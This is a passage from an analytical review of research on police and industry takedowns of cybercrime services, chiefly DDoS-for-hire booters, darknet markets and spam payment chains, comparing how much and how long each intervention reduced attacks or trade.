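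The sources also record different victims. *The Age of DDoScovery* lists 28.5 million targets, counting an address once for each day on which someone attacked it. Hiesgen and colleagues found that only 0.55% of them appeared in all four academic datasets. Some of this low overlap is expected, because telescopes and honeypots detect different kinds of attack, and only a victim of both kinds could appear in all four. The difference between the two honeypot networks is more worrying, because they detect the same kind of attack, yet 44% of the targets in the Cambridge data were missing from AmpPot's. Only about 3% of the Cambridge targets also appeared in Netscout's alerts, partly because Netscout left out minor attacks and its customers could hide addresses.

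These findings cast doubt on the estimate by Thomas and colleagues that the Cambridge honeypots record most reflection attacks. The estimate relies on overlap among their own honeypots, which cannot reveal attackers who avoid honeypots altogether. *The Far Side of DNS Amplification* (2021) compared honeypots with traffic at an internet exchange and found "a vastly disjoint set of attacks". The exchange data also missed smaller attacks because it included only a sample of packets.

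Honeypots can measure a change in attacks accurately even if they miss many of them, provided the share they record stays constant. If they always record 40% of attacks, a 30% fall in attacks still appears as a 30% fall. But that share could change at the time of the intervention. Kopp and colleagues found that booters use only a few hundred reflectors at a time and sometimes replace the whole set overnight. If operators rebuilding after a seizure happened to leave the honeypots off their new lists, the honeypots would record a fall even if the number of attacks had not changed. A fall that appears in several independent sources is therefore much stronger evidence than a precise figure from one. The December 2018 fall appears in the honeypots and in the booters' counters, but not in the flow records of traffic to victims.

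### Adding a comparison group

An interrupted time series compares a place with its own past, so anything else that changes at the same moment can distort the result. Difference-in-differences addresses this by adding a comparison group that the intervention did not reach. Researchers calculate the change in each group, then subtract the comparison group's change from the targeted group's. For example, suppose attacks fall from 100 to 60 a day in a country that police have targeted, and from 100 to 90 in a similar country that they have not. The estimated effect is (60 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30. Attacks would have fallen by the other ten anyway, perhaps because of the holidays.

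The method assumes that the two groups would have followed parallel trends without the intervention. Researchers cannot observe this, but they can check whether the trends were parallel beforehand. The intervention must also not affect the comparison group. If offenders respond by attacking people in the second country, its numbers rise and the estimated effect is too large. If news of the arrests also deters offenders there, the estimated effect is too small.

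For this reason the method does not suit the December 2018 seizures well. Booters sell to customers all over the world, so no country was clearly beyond the operation's reach, and even France is a doubtful control. The method works better for an intervention confined to one country, such as the NCA's search adverts in Britain.

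## How long takedowns of criminal services last

A booter takedown wears off as the seized sites return and attacks climb back to their old level. Vu and colleagues timed both after the seizures of December 2022. They used their log of visits to the seized domains, traffic estimates from the web analytics company Similarweb, four separate counts of DDoS attacks, and messages from HackForums and 52 Telegram channels. Some of the researchers had also helped police prepare the operation, for which the team tested working booters weekly and ranked the largest by number of attacks launched.

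### Half of the booters came back

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. US prosecutors charged six people, and the NCA arrested an 18-year-old in Britain.

Twenty-five of the booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. A few took much longer, raising the average to 66 hours. Most kept their old names and changed only the endings of their web addresses. Operators typically deleted their logs, asked customers to register again and added free days to subscriptions to make up for the interruption. Some had spare domains ready. Kopp and colleagues had seen this in December 2018, when one seized booter moved to an unused domain registered that June.

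The other 23 booters never came back. Two of their operators announced that they were giving up, and advertised their code for sale or looked for freelance work. The rest went quiet. Vu and colleagues paraphrase one message from the day after the seizures as calling the income "risky and unsustainable". The FBI operation may not have caused all 23 closures, because several booters had closed voluntarily in the few weeks before it.

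The takedown did lasting damage to the people who ran these 48 booter sites. The sites that returned lost most of their audience. Similarweb estimates that the seized domains had drawn 20,000 to 25,000 visits a day, and that their replacements drew about 5,000 two weeks after the seizures. Vu and colleagues call this a fall of 80–90%, though these rounded figures imply 75–80%. Similarweb extrapolates from partial data, but its estimates correlated closely (0.81) with the researchers' own log of visits to the seized domains.

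### How far attacks fell

Attacks recovered much sooner. Vu and colleagues put the initial fall at 20–40% worldwide, but the estimates vary across their four datasets, and raw counts differ from regression estimates even within one dataset. They used the same type of model as Collier and colleagues did for 2018, so the coefficients convert in the same way, and −0.499 for the Cambridge honeypots is a fall of 39%.

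| Dataset | Weekly attacks before and after | Raw fall | Modelled fall (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge honeypots | 45,000 to 25,000 | 44% | 39% (3% to 62%) |
| AmpPot honeypots | 80,000 to 40,000 | 50% | 43% (13% to 63%) |
| Netscout, UDP attacks | 100,000 to 70,000 | 30% | 16% (4% to 26%) |
| Netscout, TCP attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | 20% | 1% (fall of 8% to rise of 6%) |
| Booters' own counters | 55 million to 45 million | 18% | 13% (5% to 20%) |

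The modelled falls are smaller than the raw ones because the models adjust for season and trend and average over the whole period of the effect. The raw figures probably compare a typical week with a low one.

Netscout's data allow a rough difference-in-differences check, with attacks that abuse the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) as the comparison group. These attacks usually come directly from machines the attacker owns or has hijacked, while booters are better known for UDP attacks. If the 20% fall in TCP attacks was unrelated to the FBI, UDP attacks should have fallen by 20% even without the takedown. They fell by 30%, to 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 of that level, which suggests that the takedown reduced them by about 12%, close to the model's estimate of 16%. Booters also sell TCP attacks, so the takedown may have reduced those as well, and its true effect may be somewhat larger.

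The honeypots show a fall two to three times as large as the other sources do. They record only reflected attacks, which booters specialise in. Netscout's customers report only attacks of at least medium severity, which leaves out many five-minute booter attacks because they are too weak. The cheap reflected attacks that teenagers buy may therefore have fallen by around 40%, and a broader range of attacks by 13–16%. But the honeypot estimate is very imprecise, with an interval of 3% to 62%. Collier and colleagues gave an interval of 27% to 37% for the same network in 2018, and the much wider interval here is another reason to doubt that the earlier figure was so precise.

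The booters' counters total 55 million attacks a week, more than 100 times what Netscout recorded, perhaps because booters log many orders that never produce a noticeable attack. This discrepancy matters more for the total than for percentage changes.

In APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023), John Kristoff, who also worked on the study with Vu, describes a separate analysis of the takedown by Netscout's researchers. The company's worldwide totals were inconclusive, so the team examined networks and attack types that booter customers favour. Attacks on one large US broadband provider and one European hosting company dropped suddenly in mid-December and stayed low, on average, until the end of January. NTP reflection attacks were 40% lower after 15 December than in the equivalent period before. The previous year's winter decline had been gradual, which suggests that the sudden drop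 was real. However, Kristoff calls the global fall only "probable" because it overlaps with the seasonal decline. This evidence is also weaker than the regressions because the team chose the networks after an inconclusive first look.

In the Cambridge honeypots, attacks stayed low for about six weeks, rebounded in February 2023 and then rose above their earlier level. None of the other datasets shows a longer effect. A six-week fall of 20–40% prevents 2.3–4.6% of a year's attacks, and the modelled range of 13–43% gives 1.5–5%. The Cambridge data normally show about 45,000 attacks a week, so a 39% fall for six weeks means roughly 105,000 fewer attacks. Vu and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound because attacks usually dip at Christmas.

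### Why visits stayed low while attacks recovered

By February 2023 attacks were back to normal levels, but the booters that had returned had only about a fifth to a quarter of their old traffic. It must have been that either someone else was supplying attacks or each visitor was ordering more of them.

There is direct evidence for the first explanation. The Similarweb figures cover the seized booters, their replacements and the NCA's fake sites, but not booters that the FBI left alone or that opened later. The booters' own counters fill part of this gap. They show that two large booters, which together accounted for more than half of all self-reported attacks, stayed roughly the same size through both waves of seizures. The recovery came from many small new services, none of which won a large share, whereas in 2018 a single survivor had taken over most of the market.

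Customer turnover would produce the same pattern, because new customers have no loyalty to a site that disappeared before they arrived. Visits to the returned sites therefore show how much business their operators lost, but they are weak evidence of how many victims were spared.

The second explanation is that visits are a poor guide to attacks. A casual customer may open a booter's website several times to launch two or three attacks, whereas a reseller's software can order hundreds through the API without anybody opening the site. In an extreme case from Vu and colleagues' log, one API key repeatedly ordered three-hour TCP attacks on a few victims, apparently without its owner noticing that the police had seized the domain. Most resellers did notice, and the number of addresses sending automated orders to the seized domains dropped from more than 1,200 a day to around 100 within a week.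 They had presumably found their supplier's new address, switched suppliers or given up.

If heavy users returned and casual ones did not, visits would stay low while attacks recovered. This is close to what the friction view predicts, and Vu and colleagues describe the remaining users as a smaller and more committed group. But it would only partly support that view, because a takedown could put off most of a booter's customers and still prevent few attacks if those who leave are the ones who attack least. Nobody has linked customers to their attacks across both waves, so the two explanations cannot be separated.

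### The second wave

On 5 May 2023 the FBI seized 13 more domains, belonging to 11 booters. All 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours. None of the four datasets shows a statistically significant fall in attacks.

Operators had learned from the first wave. They typically got a site working two hours after buying a new domain, down from eight in December. They had also begun to leave American registrars. Namecheap registered 82% of the domains the FBI seized in the first wave but 54% in the second, and the share registered in the United States fell from 88% to 69%. The second wave included only 13 domains, so these percentages are rough, but they fit the warning by Clayton and colleagues that criminals who share a supplier out of convenience can leave it.

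The failure of the second seizure does not show that booters had become immune. The FBI had already seized nine of the 11 sites once, and they had come back. The operators most likely to quit had done so in December, so it is unsurprising that all the persistent ones returned. The returned sites had also lost most of their visitors by the second seizure. The share of attacks that depended on these 11 booters, *s* in the formula *s*(1 − *d*), was probably small, so closing them could not have reduced attacks by much even if none of their customers had moved.

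The evidence for "no effect" also varies in strength. The estimated change in the booters' own counters is almost exactly zero, with an interval from a 9% fall to a 9% rise. Netscout's UDP data shows a 3% rise and rules out a fall of more than about 10%. The honeypots are much less informative. The Cambridge network's estimate is a 27% rise and AmpPot's is a 33% fall, but neither differs significantly from zero, so a moderate fall in reflected attacks could have gone undetected.

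### Did the 2018 effect last six weeks or ten?

Vu and colleagues write that attacks took around six weeks to recover, about as long as in 2018, and cite Collier and colleagues for the 2018 figure, but Collier and colleagues reported at least ten weeks. The two research teams overlap, and the later paper offers no new estimate for 2018, so the six-week figure looks like a loose summary rather than a correction. A 32% drop lasting six weeks would prevent 3.7% of a year's attacks, compared with 6% if it lasted ten weeks.

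The booters' own attack counters support the longer figure. After the 2018 seizures, attacks recovered slightly and then levelled off below their earlier trend until March 2019, when one of the seized booters returned under a similar name. Some short-lived booters opened in the meantime but made little difference to the total.

If ten weeks is right, the 2022 operation had a shorter effect than the 2018 one, despite being larger. Operators may have learned to rebuild faster. Market structure may also explain the difference, because the 2018 seizures closed two of the three largest booters, whereas the two largest survived in 2022. This second explanation would support the concentration view, that which booters police close matters more than how many. Two operations, measured with overlapping but different data, are not enough to show which explanation is right.

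### Webstresser and the attacks on the Netherlands

The closure of Webstresser is the best test of removing one large supplier. On 24 April 2018 police seized its domain and arrested its alleged administrators in Britain, Croatia, Canada and Serbia. It had more than 138,000 registered users, and its attack logs suggest it was about as big as any other booter at the time. It also sold capacity to smaller booters, several of which disappeared at about the same time.

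Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks worldwide fell by 21% (interval 12% to 30%) for only three weeks, starting about two weeks after the seizure. This reduction equals about 1.2% of a year's attacks. The two biggest remaining booters carried on largely as before, and new ones began to appear after a couple of weeks.

The fall was larger and longer in some countries: 29% for nine weeks in Germany, 29% for six weeks in Poland and 24% for four weeks in the United States. It was not significant in Britain or Russia. Attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146% for four weeks, which Collier and colleagues attribute to reprisals against the Dutch police, who had led the operation. The timing and target are consistent with this, but honeypots don't record attackers' motives. Collier and colleagues also suggest that the reprisals distorted the worldwide total, which might explain why the fall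 seemed to start late.

The displacement formula does not count the harm from retaliation. In this case the retaliation was large for one country and faded within a month. Collier and colleagues found no comparable rise after the seizures that December.

### Operation PowerOFF since 2023

Operation PowerOFF is a joint police campaign against booters. Since the second wave, police have increasingly gone after things harder to replace than a domain. In April 2024 German police took down a booter, arrested its operators and seized its databases and servers. In November 2024 they arrested two people in a case against a popular website that reviewed DDoS services. Just before Christmas that year, an international operation seized 27 booters, arrested three operators and identified 300 users.

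The largest recent action began on 13 April 2026. Europol's statement, quoted in Security Affairs' *Operation PowerOFF*, lists 21 participating countries, 53 domains, four arrests, 25 search warrants and more than 75,000 warnings to users. American authorities seized services linked to eight domains, including Vac Stresser and Mythical Stress, which both claimed to launch tens of thousands of attacks a day. According to the U.S. Justice Department, investigators also searched the booters' back-end servers. Over four years, American authorities had seized more than 100 such domains and charged more than 11 people.

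These figures describe police activity, not the number of attacks. In the same announcement, the department acknowledges that booters "have continued to proliferate" in recent years. NightmareStresser, which called itself the longest-running service of its kind, stayed in business after the department seized one of its domains in 2022. The department seized another in September 2026. Greig reports an estimate of more than 550,000 users and prices from €25 to €19,999.

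How often police act limits how many attacks they can prevent. If each action suppresses attacks for six weeks, police would need eight or nine a year to keep attacks down continuously. They carried out four large ones, in December 2022, May 2023, December 2024 and April 2026. Even if all four had worked as well as the first, which the second did not, they would have covered about 24 of the 173 weeks from the first to the last and prevented some 2–6% of attacks over that period.

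This calculation omits any gradual effect on the market. Vu and colleagues argue that the seizures, warnings and industry measures together have held back the market's growth, at least in the short term. They also found that HackForums users generally no longer think booters are legal or ignored by the police, as many did five years earlier. But it is hard to tell how much of any long-term change comes from takedowns. Since 2021, network operators have been working to block traffic with forged return addresses. Every reflected attack needs such traffic, so blocking it could reduce the number of these attacks without any police involvement.

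Vu and colleagues point out that comparable disruption of a market like the narcotics trade takes decades of work and tens of billions of dollars a year. By that standard, preventing a few per cent of attacks for the cost of seizing some domains may be a reasonable return.

### Darknet markets

Darknet markets resemble booters in that customers can move to another site with a similar layout and the sites depend on trust between strangers. But a booter supplies the attack itself, while a darknet market only connects buyers with independent sellers, who remain after it closes. Researchers can measure sellers, sales and prices by copying the listings at regular intervals.

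After the FBI closed the first Silk Road in October 2013, sellers quickly moved to rival markets. Black Market Reloaded doubled its number of dealers in six weeks, and Sheep more than quadrupled its number. These figures suggest that crime merely moved, but Décary-Hétu and Giommoni (2017) point out in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* that growth at the surviving markets does not prove it. The dealers who switched might sell less than before, so only a comparison of the whole trade before and after the closure can show whether crime fell.

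They made such a comparison for Operation Onymous, in which American and European police closed several markets in November 2014 and arrested 17 people, including the administrator of Silk Road 2. Their data covers five markets, including Agora and Evolution, which survived. Agora had been the largest market by number of listings, and Evolution the third largest.

Operation Onymous affected the online drug trade for less than two months. Some dealers moved to surviving markets, and many retired soon after the operation. Prices did not rise, which is surprising because, in the standard economic account of drug enforcement, arrests work like a tax. Dealers charge more to cover the extra risk, and buyers buy less. Prices may have stayed level because the remaining dealers had enough stock to replace what the departing dealers had been selling, or because they did not think the risk had increased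 by much.

Décary-Hétu and Giommoni summarise an earlier study by Soska and Christin, which found a similar pattern in sales after Onymous. Sales fell significantly, then grew quickly at Evolution and Agora after a few weeks. The earlier closure of Silk Road had less effect, since a competitor soon absorbed much of its trade. Soska and Christin judged the overall record of takedowns to be "mixed at best".

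*Lost in the Dream?* (Van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) examines Operation Bayonet, a police attempt to exploit displacement in the summer of 2017. The FBI shut down AlphaBay while Dutch police secretly ran another market, Hansa. The agencies expected AlphaBay's users to move to Hansa, where the police could watch them, and many did. The Dutch police then closed Hansa as well.

The study followed the sellers who moved to a third site, Dream Market. According to TNW (2017), 54% of those who came from AlphaBay or Hansa kept both their username and their PGP key, the encryption key that proves a seller's identity to customers. They evidently feared losing their reputation more than they feared the police. TNW also reports that many more sellers with no history appeared on Dream Market after the Dutch operation became public.

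Bayonet probably hurt even the sellers who stayed in business, because those who started again under new names lost years of good reviews. But a seller without a history might also be a newcomer, and counting identities cannot distinguish newcomers from returning sellers or show whether total sales fell. Bayonet is therefore better evidence that police can damage trust than that they can reduce trade.

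Sellers of stolen data seem to keep moving along the same routes after a police operation. *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets* maps how sellers moved between darknet sites before and after one such operation. Nearly all the markets had some connection to one another through shared sellers. The pattern of movement remained stable, and where sellers had moved before the operation predicted where they moved afterwards. If displacement is predictable, police can prepare to act at the next market as well, as they did with Hansa.

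### Botnets, ransomware and infostealers

There are few measurements of crime before and after takedowns of other criminal services. Most figures come from the police or security companies and are usually counts of infected machines or recovered data.

The best academic evidence on botnets concerns Conficker, a malicious program that infected millions of computers. Defenders "sinkholed" it by redirecting the infected machines' requests for instructions to servers under their own control. This made the botnet useless to its operators, because the machines no longer took orders from them. Vu and colleagues cite research showing that millions of machines were still infected years later, despite a large clean-up effort. Those machines remained exposed to other attackers.

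The security company Trend Micro similarly found that many of the home and office routers in the VPNFilter botnet were still compromised two years after its disruption. For Moobot, another router botnet, an analyst looked for a change in one criminal activity, scanning the internet for routers that still had their factory passwords. Scans fell at about the time of the takedown, but the fall was not statistically significant.

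Ransomware groups can also return quickly. In February 2024, an international coalition seized the infrastructure of the ransomware group LockBit in Operation Cronos. LockBit resurfaced within a week, which is comparable to the 19 hours the typical returning booter took. In both cases, a working website is weak evidence of how many customers came back. The 2022 booter seizures cut traffic to the sites that returned by about four-fifths, which a count of sites would have missed.

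Infostealers are programs that copy passwords and other private data from infected computers. Criminals often rent them by subscription, as they do booters. Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026) reports that authorities in several countries acted between 15 and 19 June 2026 against malware that its makers offered as a service to other criminals. One target was the infostealer StealC. *'27 million stolen login credentials have been recovered'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the authorities also froze money and servers and cleaned infected websites.

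Less than five months later, on 12 November, police announced that they had dismantled StealC's network again, along with two other malware operations. Either the service had been rebuilt or the June action had missed part of it. *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026) reports that 6.4 million stolen logins came to light this time. The drop from 27 million does not show that the first takedown worked, because the two operations covered different sets of malware, and both numbers depend on which servers the police seized and how long criminals had been storing data on them.

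## When payment firms, hosts and forums cut off criminal services

A seized booter can be back within a day because a new domain costs a few dollars. A bank, a payment account or a busy forum is harder to replace. On the concentration view, losing one of these should therefore hurt criminals for longer, provided that many depend on it and the company keeps them out.

### Three banks behind the spam

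Email spam is the clearest case of concentration. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis et al., 2011) studied spam for medicines, replica luxury goods and pirated software. By then most spammers worked on commission, typically 30–50% of each sale, for "affiliate programs" that supplied the website, took the payment and arranged delivery. Every program needed a registrar, a host and a bank, and the study examined which would be hardest to replace.

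Between August and October 2010, researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam, worked out which program ran each shop, and placed more than 100 orders. Their card issuer identified the bank that received the money for 76 of those orders, and only 13 banks were involved. When the researchers weighted the programs by how much spam advertised them, three banks handled the payments for more than 95% of the goods.

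| Supplier | Largest one's share, by spam volume | Alternatives | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain registrar | almost 40% | about 900 for generic endings such as .com | often under $1 a domain in bulk |
| Web host | just over 10% | thousands of hosts and millions of hijacked computers | from about $30 a month |
| Seller's bank | over 60% | few banks accept such business | days or weeks of negotiation |

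The registrar in the first row had a large share of the market, but customers could easily leave it. Levchenko and colleagues summarise an earlier study, by Liu and several members of the same team, which found that spammers adapted very quickly when registrars acted against them. This fits the move from .cn to .ru addresses after China tightened its rules, and the booters' gradual move away from American registrars after December 2022. Preventing such moves would require action by nearly every registrar in the world.

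Banks were different because a seller had to persuade one to take its business. The team could not find even a middleman who would provide a working card account in less than five days. During four more months of orders after the main study, many programs changed banks, but only one new bank appeared.

The team identified which banks sellers used, but not how many banks would have accepted them. It also assumed that every shop in a program used the same bank, and checked this with only a few orders per program.

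### What happened when banks closed the accounts

A seller needs a merchant account with a bank to take card payments. Visa or Mastercard passes each payment request from the seller's bank to the customer's bank. An ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale for this, while a high-risk seller might pay 10% or more. Banks also commonly hold back 10% of a high-risk seller's revenue for 90 to 180 days, in case customers demand refunds. A seller who loses the account may also lose the money held back.

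From late 2011, owners of brands such as Viagra could quickly attack these accounts. A brand owner placed an undercover order and reported the shop to the card network, which traced the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines. To measure the results, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, followed 40 programs, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling pirated software. They attempted 676 orders over about two years, of which 429 succeeded, and obtained the dates of roughly 170 complaints.

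Complaints worked in the narrow sense that, in all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days. The team then examined the outcomes of later orders from the same program, comparing accounts that had drawn a complaint with accounts that had gone out of use for other reasons.

| Next orders from the program | Medicines, no complaint (141 accounts) | Medicines, complaint (32) | Software, no complaint (44) | Software, complaint (16) |
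|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 35% | 9% | 41% | 13% |
| Went through another bank | 47% | 78% | 41% | 50% |
| All failed | 18% | 13% | 18% | 38% |

Complaints about medicine sellers mostly pushed them from one bank to another. Programs that drew a complaint were no more likely to stop taking payments than those that did not. Switching banks could still be expensive. In many cases a program stood to lose more than $1 million in withheld revenue, while the undercover order cost a few tens of dollars.

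Software sellers seem to have fared much worse, but the table is weak evidence of that. Six of 16 accounts led to a dead end after a complaint, compared with eight of 44 that drew no complaint, and with so few accounts the difference could be chance. The sellers' messages to each other are better evidence. In November 2011 one large software company began to complain about every program selling counterfeit software and each new account a program opened. One program told its advertisers that it was closing until it found a new bank. A member of a Russian-speaking forum wrote that "the sun is setting" on the trade, and a week later reported that all the programs had closed.

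That overstates it, because the team still placed some orders successfully. Two programs kept their banks by replacing the complaining company's products with other companies' products, since only a brand's owner could complain about its sale. The sellers were also unlucky, because one of the four banks that had served them, Latvijas Krajbanka, was caught up in a Baltic banking crisis at about the same time. Some sellers may also have refused orders because they had learned to spot undercover buyers.

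Sellers adapted in other ways, most of which lost them business. Some demanded identity documents from new customers, and one advertiser complained that only about 10% of their orders now went through. Others hid what they sold from the card networks. In 2010, nearly 90% of the pharmacy payments carried the correct description of the business, but by mid-2012 only about 30% did. This let sellers keep taking card payments, but a bank that discovered the deception could close the account without waiting for a brand owner to complain.

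McCoy and colleagues measured whether sellers could take payments, but not how many pills or programs people bought or how much spam they received. A customer whose card was refused may have found another shop, so the study is better evidence that cut-offs raise sellers' costs than that they reduce crime.

### PayPal and the booters

Booters were too small to use the same banks. A dedicated card account for a high-risk seller cost around $25,000 to $50,000, which few booters could have earned back, so they used PayPal instead. Asylum Stresser, for example, took 99.4% of its revenue through PayPal.

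Karami and colleagues tested what would happen if PayPal closed these accounts. They wrote software that visited the booters' payment pages and recorded the PayPal account behind each one. From 22 April to 7 June 2014 they only monitored the accounts. They then began reporting them to PayPal, which investigated, froze the money in them and looked for others. The analysis covers 23 booters that had been able to accept PayPal at least half the time before the reporting began.

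The average life of a booter's PayPal account fell from about eight days to three. Before the intervention, 70–80% of the booters could take PayPal on a given day. That share fell to about half within a day or two, then to a low of around 10%, and stayed between 10% and 30% until the study ended in late July. Seven of the 23 booters closed. The owners of one posted a message on its front page blaming PayPal for forcing them to pay for servers out of their own pockets.

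The study exaggerates the fall a little because it chose booters whose payments had been working. Some of them were likely to get worse anyway, and booters often fail without outside intervention. But that would produce a gradual decline, and this one began within a day or two of the first reports. A more serious limitation is that the study did not count attacks and lasted only about seven weeks after the cut-off began.

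Two booters kept PayPal almost without interruption by opening new accounts as fast as PayPal closed the old ones, going through 22 and 17 accounts in those weeks. Others made their accounts harder to trace, which meant more work for their staff and slower purchases for their customers. Because opening another PayPal account was much easier than finding another bank, PayPal was a chokepoint only while somebody kept checking for new accounts.

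Somebody hacked vDOS, one of the most successful booters, and leaked its database, which provides better evidence of what customers did. *Booted* (Brunt, Pandey and McCoy, 2017) uses the leak to follow two years of trading, in which vDOS earned over $597,000 and launched 915,000 attacks. According to KrebsOnSecurity's (2017) report on the paper, revenue peaked at more than $42,000 a month just before PayPal acted against vDOS in the summer of 2015, and was just over $20,000 in the last full month on record.

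vDOS's loss was smaller at first. In August 2015 its PayPal payments were $12,458 (44%) below their average for the previous five months, while its Bitcoin payments were $6,360 (71%) above theirs. These figures imply that its monthly income through the two channels fell by only 16%, from about $37,500 to about $31,400. The next month it received $18,167 in card payments through other processing companies. Most of these companies soon closed its accounts, probably because they had learned what it sold. By June 2016 its card income had fallen to $1,700, and in July it received only Bitcoin payments.

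Only 11% of the booter's customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to Collier and colleagues' research summary. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) draws on the same leak and also concludes that people used to regulated payment methods were unlikely to change. This is the best support for the friction view in the payment studies, because these customers had already found a booter, trusted it and paid it, and one extra step was still enough to lose most of them.

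The 11% is the share of customers who stayed with one booter. The other 89% did not necessarily give up buying attacks, since they could have gone to a competitor that still took PayPal. Karami and colleagues had found the year before that a few booters usually still accepted it.

vDOS's Bitcoin revenue also grew from about $9,000 a month to something close to $20,000, far more than one would expect if only a ninth of the PayPal customers had moved and each had spent as before. Most of the growth probably came from newcomers who were comfortable with Bitcoin, or from a few heavy users such as resellers. Either way, the market was replacing the customers it had lost.

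Attacks fell along with revenue, from just under 100,000 in the highest recorded month to just under 60,000 a month at the end, which Brunt and colleagues describe as a 40% decrease. Measuring from the highest month makes any fall look larger, though the data here were incomplete and probably missed the true peak. Nobody knows how many of the roughly 40,000 attacks a month that vDOS lost were launched through other booters instead.

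vDOS had very low costs, so it probably remained profitable until Israeli police arrested its two alleged operators in September 2016. An anonymous commenter on the KrebsOnSecurity article went further and argued that it had done better out of Bitcoin, because PayPal had been freezing so much of its earlier income. There is no evidence for this beyond the comment. But revenue that ends up in a frozen account is worth nothing to the seller, so the fall in what the owners could actually spend may have been smaller than the fall in sales.

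### The closure of HackForums' booter section

There is no count of attacks across the whole market for PayPal's action, so only the HackForums cut-off can be compared directly with the seizures. On 28 October 2016 the forum's owner removed the section where members compared, reviewed and bought booters, and banned advertisements for them. Collier and colleagues estimate that attacks worldwide were then 30% lower (interval 25% to 33%) for 13 weeks, the longest effect in their model.

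The closure would have prevented about 7.5% of a year's attacks, compared with about 6% for the seizures of December 2018 and 1.2% for Webstresser. It took a telephone call from an FBI agent, and the only other cost was any advertising revenue HackForums lost.

The mechanism is plausible because nobody can quickly rebuild a forum where thousands of strangers recommend sellers to one another. Booter users set up a replacement, stresserforums.net, a few months later. It had almost 800 members and just over 7,000 posts when it closed in April 2018, and several later forums with the same name never became popular.

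A comparison with vDOS, the best-known booter, also suggests that the closure reduced attacks. vDOS had been launching tens of thousands of attacks a month when it went offline seven weeks earlier, after police arrested the men said to run it, yet the model shows no separate dip after the arrests. If its customers switched to other booters so easily that attacks did not fall, while the loss of the forum caused a large drop, then the forum was harder to replace than any seller on it. However, the series begins only in June 2016, so the model has little data for estimating the expected level that September.

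HackForums closed its booter section after seven weeks in which the largest denial-of-service attack then on record hit Brian Krebs's website, the Mirai botnet's creator published its code on HackForums, and another Mirai botnet made Twitter, Netflix and PayPal unreachable for many people. These events gave users reason to expect police attention even without the closure.

The police then supplied it. Between 5 and 9 December 2016, in the sixth week of the 13, forces in 13 countries arrested 34 people, most of them suspected of buying attacks, and interviewed and cautioned 101. The results for individual countries suggest that this mattered:

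| Country attacked | Change after the closure | Duration | Took part in the December arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | −52% | 15 weeks | yes |
| United Kingdom | −48% | 15 weeks | yes |
| Netherlands | −35% | 15 weeks | yes |
| Germany | −32% | 7 weeks | no |
| United States | −30% | 7 weeks | yes |
| Russia | −13% | 14 weeks | no |
| Poland | +2% (not significant) | none | no |

The three countries with the largest falls in attacks all took part in the arrests, and in each the fall lasted 15 weeks. In Germany, which did not take part, attacks recovered after seven weeks. The United States and Russia do not fit this pattern, and seven countries are too few to be conclusive, but the arrests probably account for some of the 13 weeks. Christmas, which was also in that period, accounts for others.

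Closing a section of a forum did about as much as seizing 15 domains and charging three people, but these events don't show that a cut-off works better than a seizure. The 30% fall and the 32% fall of December 2018 are the same within their margins of error. The three-week difference in duration depends on where the researchers judged that each dip ended, and the comparison includes only one cut-off.

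Neither the closure nor the disruption of PayPal payments removed enough demand to prevent a boom in attacks. In most of the countries Collier and colleagues examined, attacks were level until the start of 2017 and then grew steadily for two years. The growth began just as the effect of the closure was wearing off, and after PayPal had stopped being a dependable way for booters to take money. Perhaps the market would have grown faster without these measures.

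### McColo and the recovery of spam

McColo, a hosting company in California, rented servers to the people who controlled six major botnets, which sent much of the world's spam. On 11 November 2008, the networks that connected McColo to the internet disconnected it, and the infected computers in those botnets stopped receiving instructions.

Reported falls in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus, which publishes lists of spam sources, saw about 60% fewer delivery attempts. It suggests that the lowest figures came from companies that counted only the spam left after such lists had blocked most of it.

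McColo briefly reconnected to the internet through the network operator Telia, and the botnets resumed sending spam in the few hours before Telia cancelled the connection. Such evidence is unusual, and it leaves little doubt that McColo's disconnection caused the drop in spam.

*How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined seven weeks of incoming email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam fell sharply there too, but the shutdown disproportionately affected some of the improvised rules the provider used to recognise it. Virus Bulletin's *McColo shutdown not felt the same by all recipients* (2009) also reports that some methods of blocking spam became less effective afterwards. This suggests that filters were already catching much of the spam that vanished. If so, people with good filters would have seen a smaller drop in spam than the headline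 figure, although their provider had less of it to process.

The McColo shutdown reduced spam for about four months. Hines (2009) reported in *Google: Spam Keeps on Trucking* that by the second half of March 2009, Google's email security division was seeing as much spam as before the shutdown. Using a security company's data, *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009) also found that total spam returned to its old level, although 87% of the regions that sent spam temporarily sent less. If spam fell 60% and then recovered steadily over 18 weeks, the shutdown prevented about a tenth of a year's spam.

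That is more than any booter intervention achieved, because so much depended on one company. But the botnets' owners could rent servers elsewhere, and once they had rebuilt, stopping them again would have meant disconnecting a different host. By the tests Clayton and colleagues later proposed, the concentration was real but had no structural reason behind it.

Booters' hosts are an even less promising target. Karami and colleagues found two hosting providers, both connected to the same internet company, that actively sought booter operators as customers. The researchers proposed pressing such hosts, and protection services like Cloudflare, to drop booters, but conceded that this would raise the booters' costs only slightly unless the pressure was enormous.

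### What makes a cut-off last

The cases differ most in how long sellers took to replace what they had lost: hours for a domain, a few days for a PayPal account, and days or weeks for a bank. Frozen money added to the difference, because a seller who lost an account paid for a new one and also lost the balance in the old one. These delays and losses matter more than the number of providers. There were only a handful of large forums and hosts for booters, but a seller could move to another without permission, whereas each new bank had to agree to take the seller's business.

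Closing one account did not keep any seller out. McCoy and colleagues conclude that complaints "here and there" raise sellers' costs but rarely persuade them to stop. The software company did better than the drug companies because it targeted every program and every replacement account, so any bank that took on one of these sellers could expect trouble. The pharmacy trade was larger and richer, the drug companies targeted it less thoroughly, and most of its programs found another bank.

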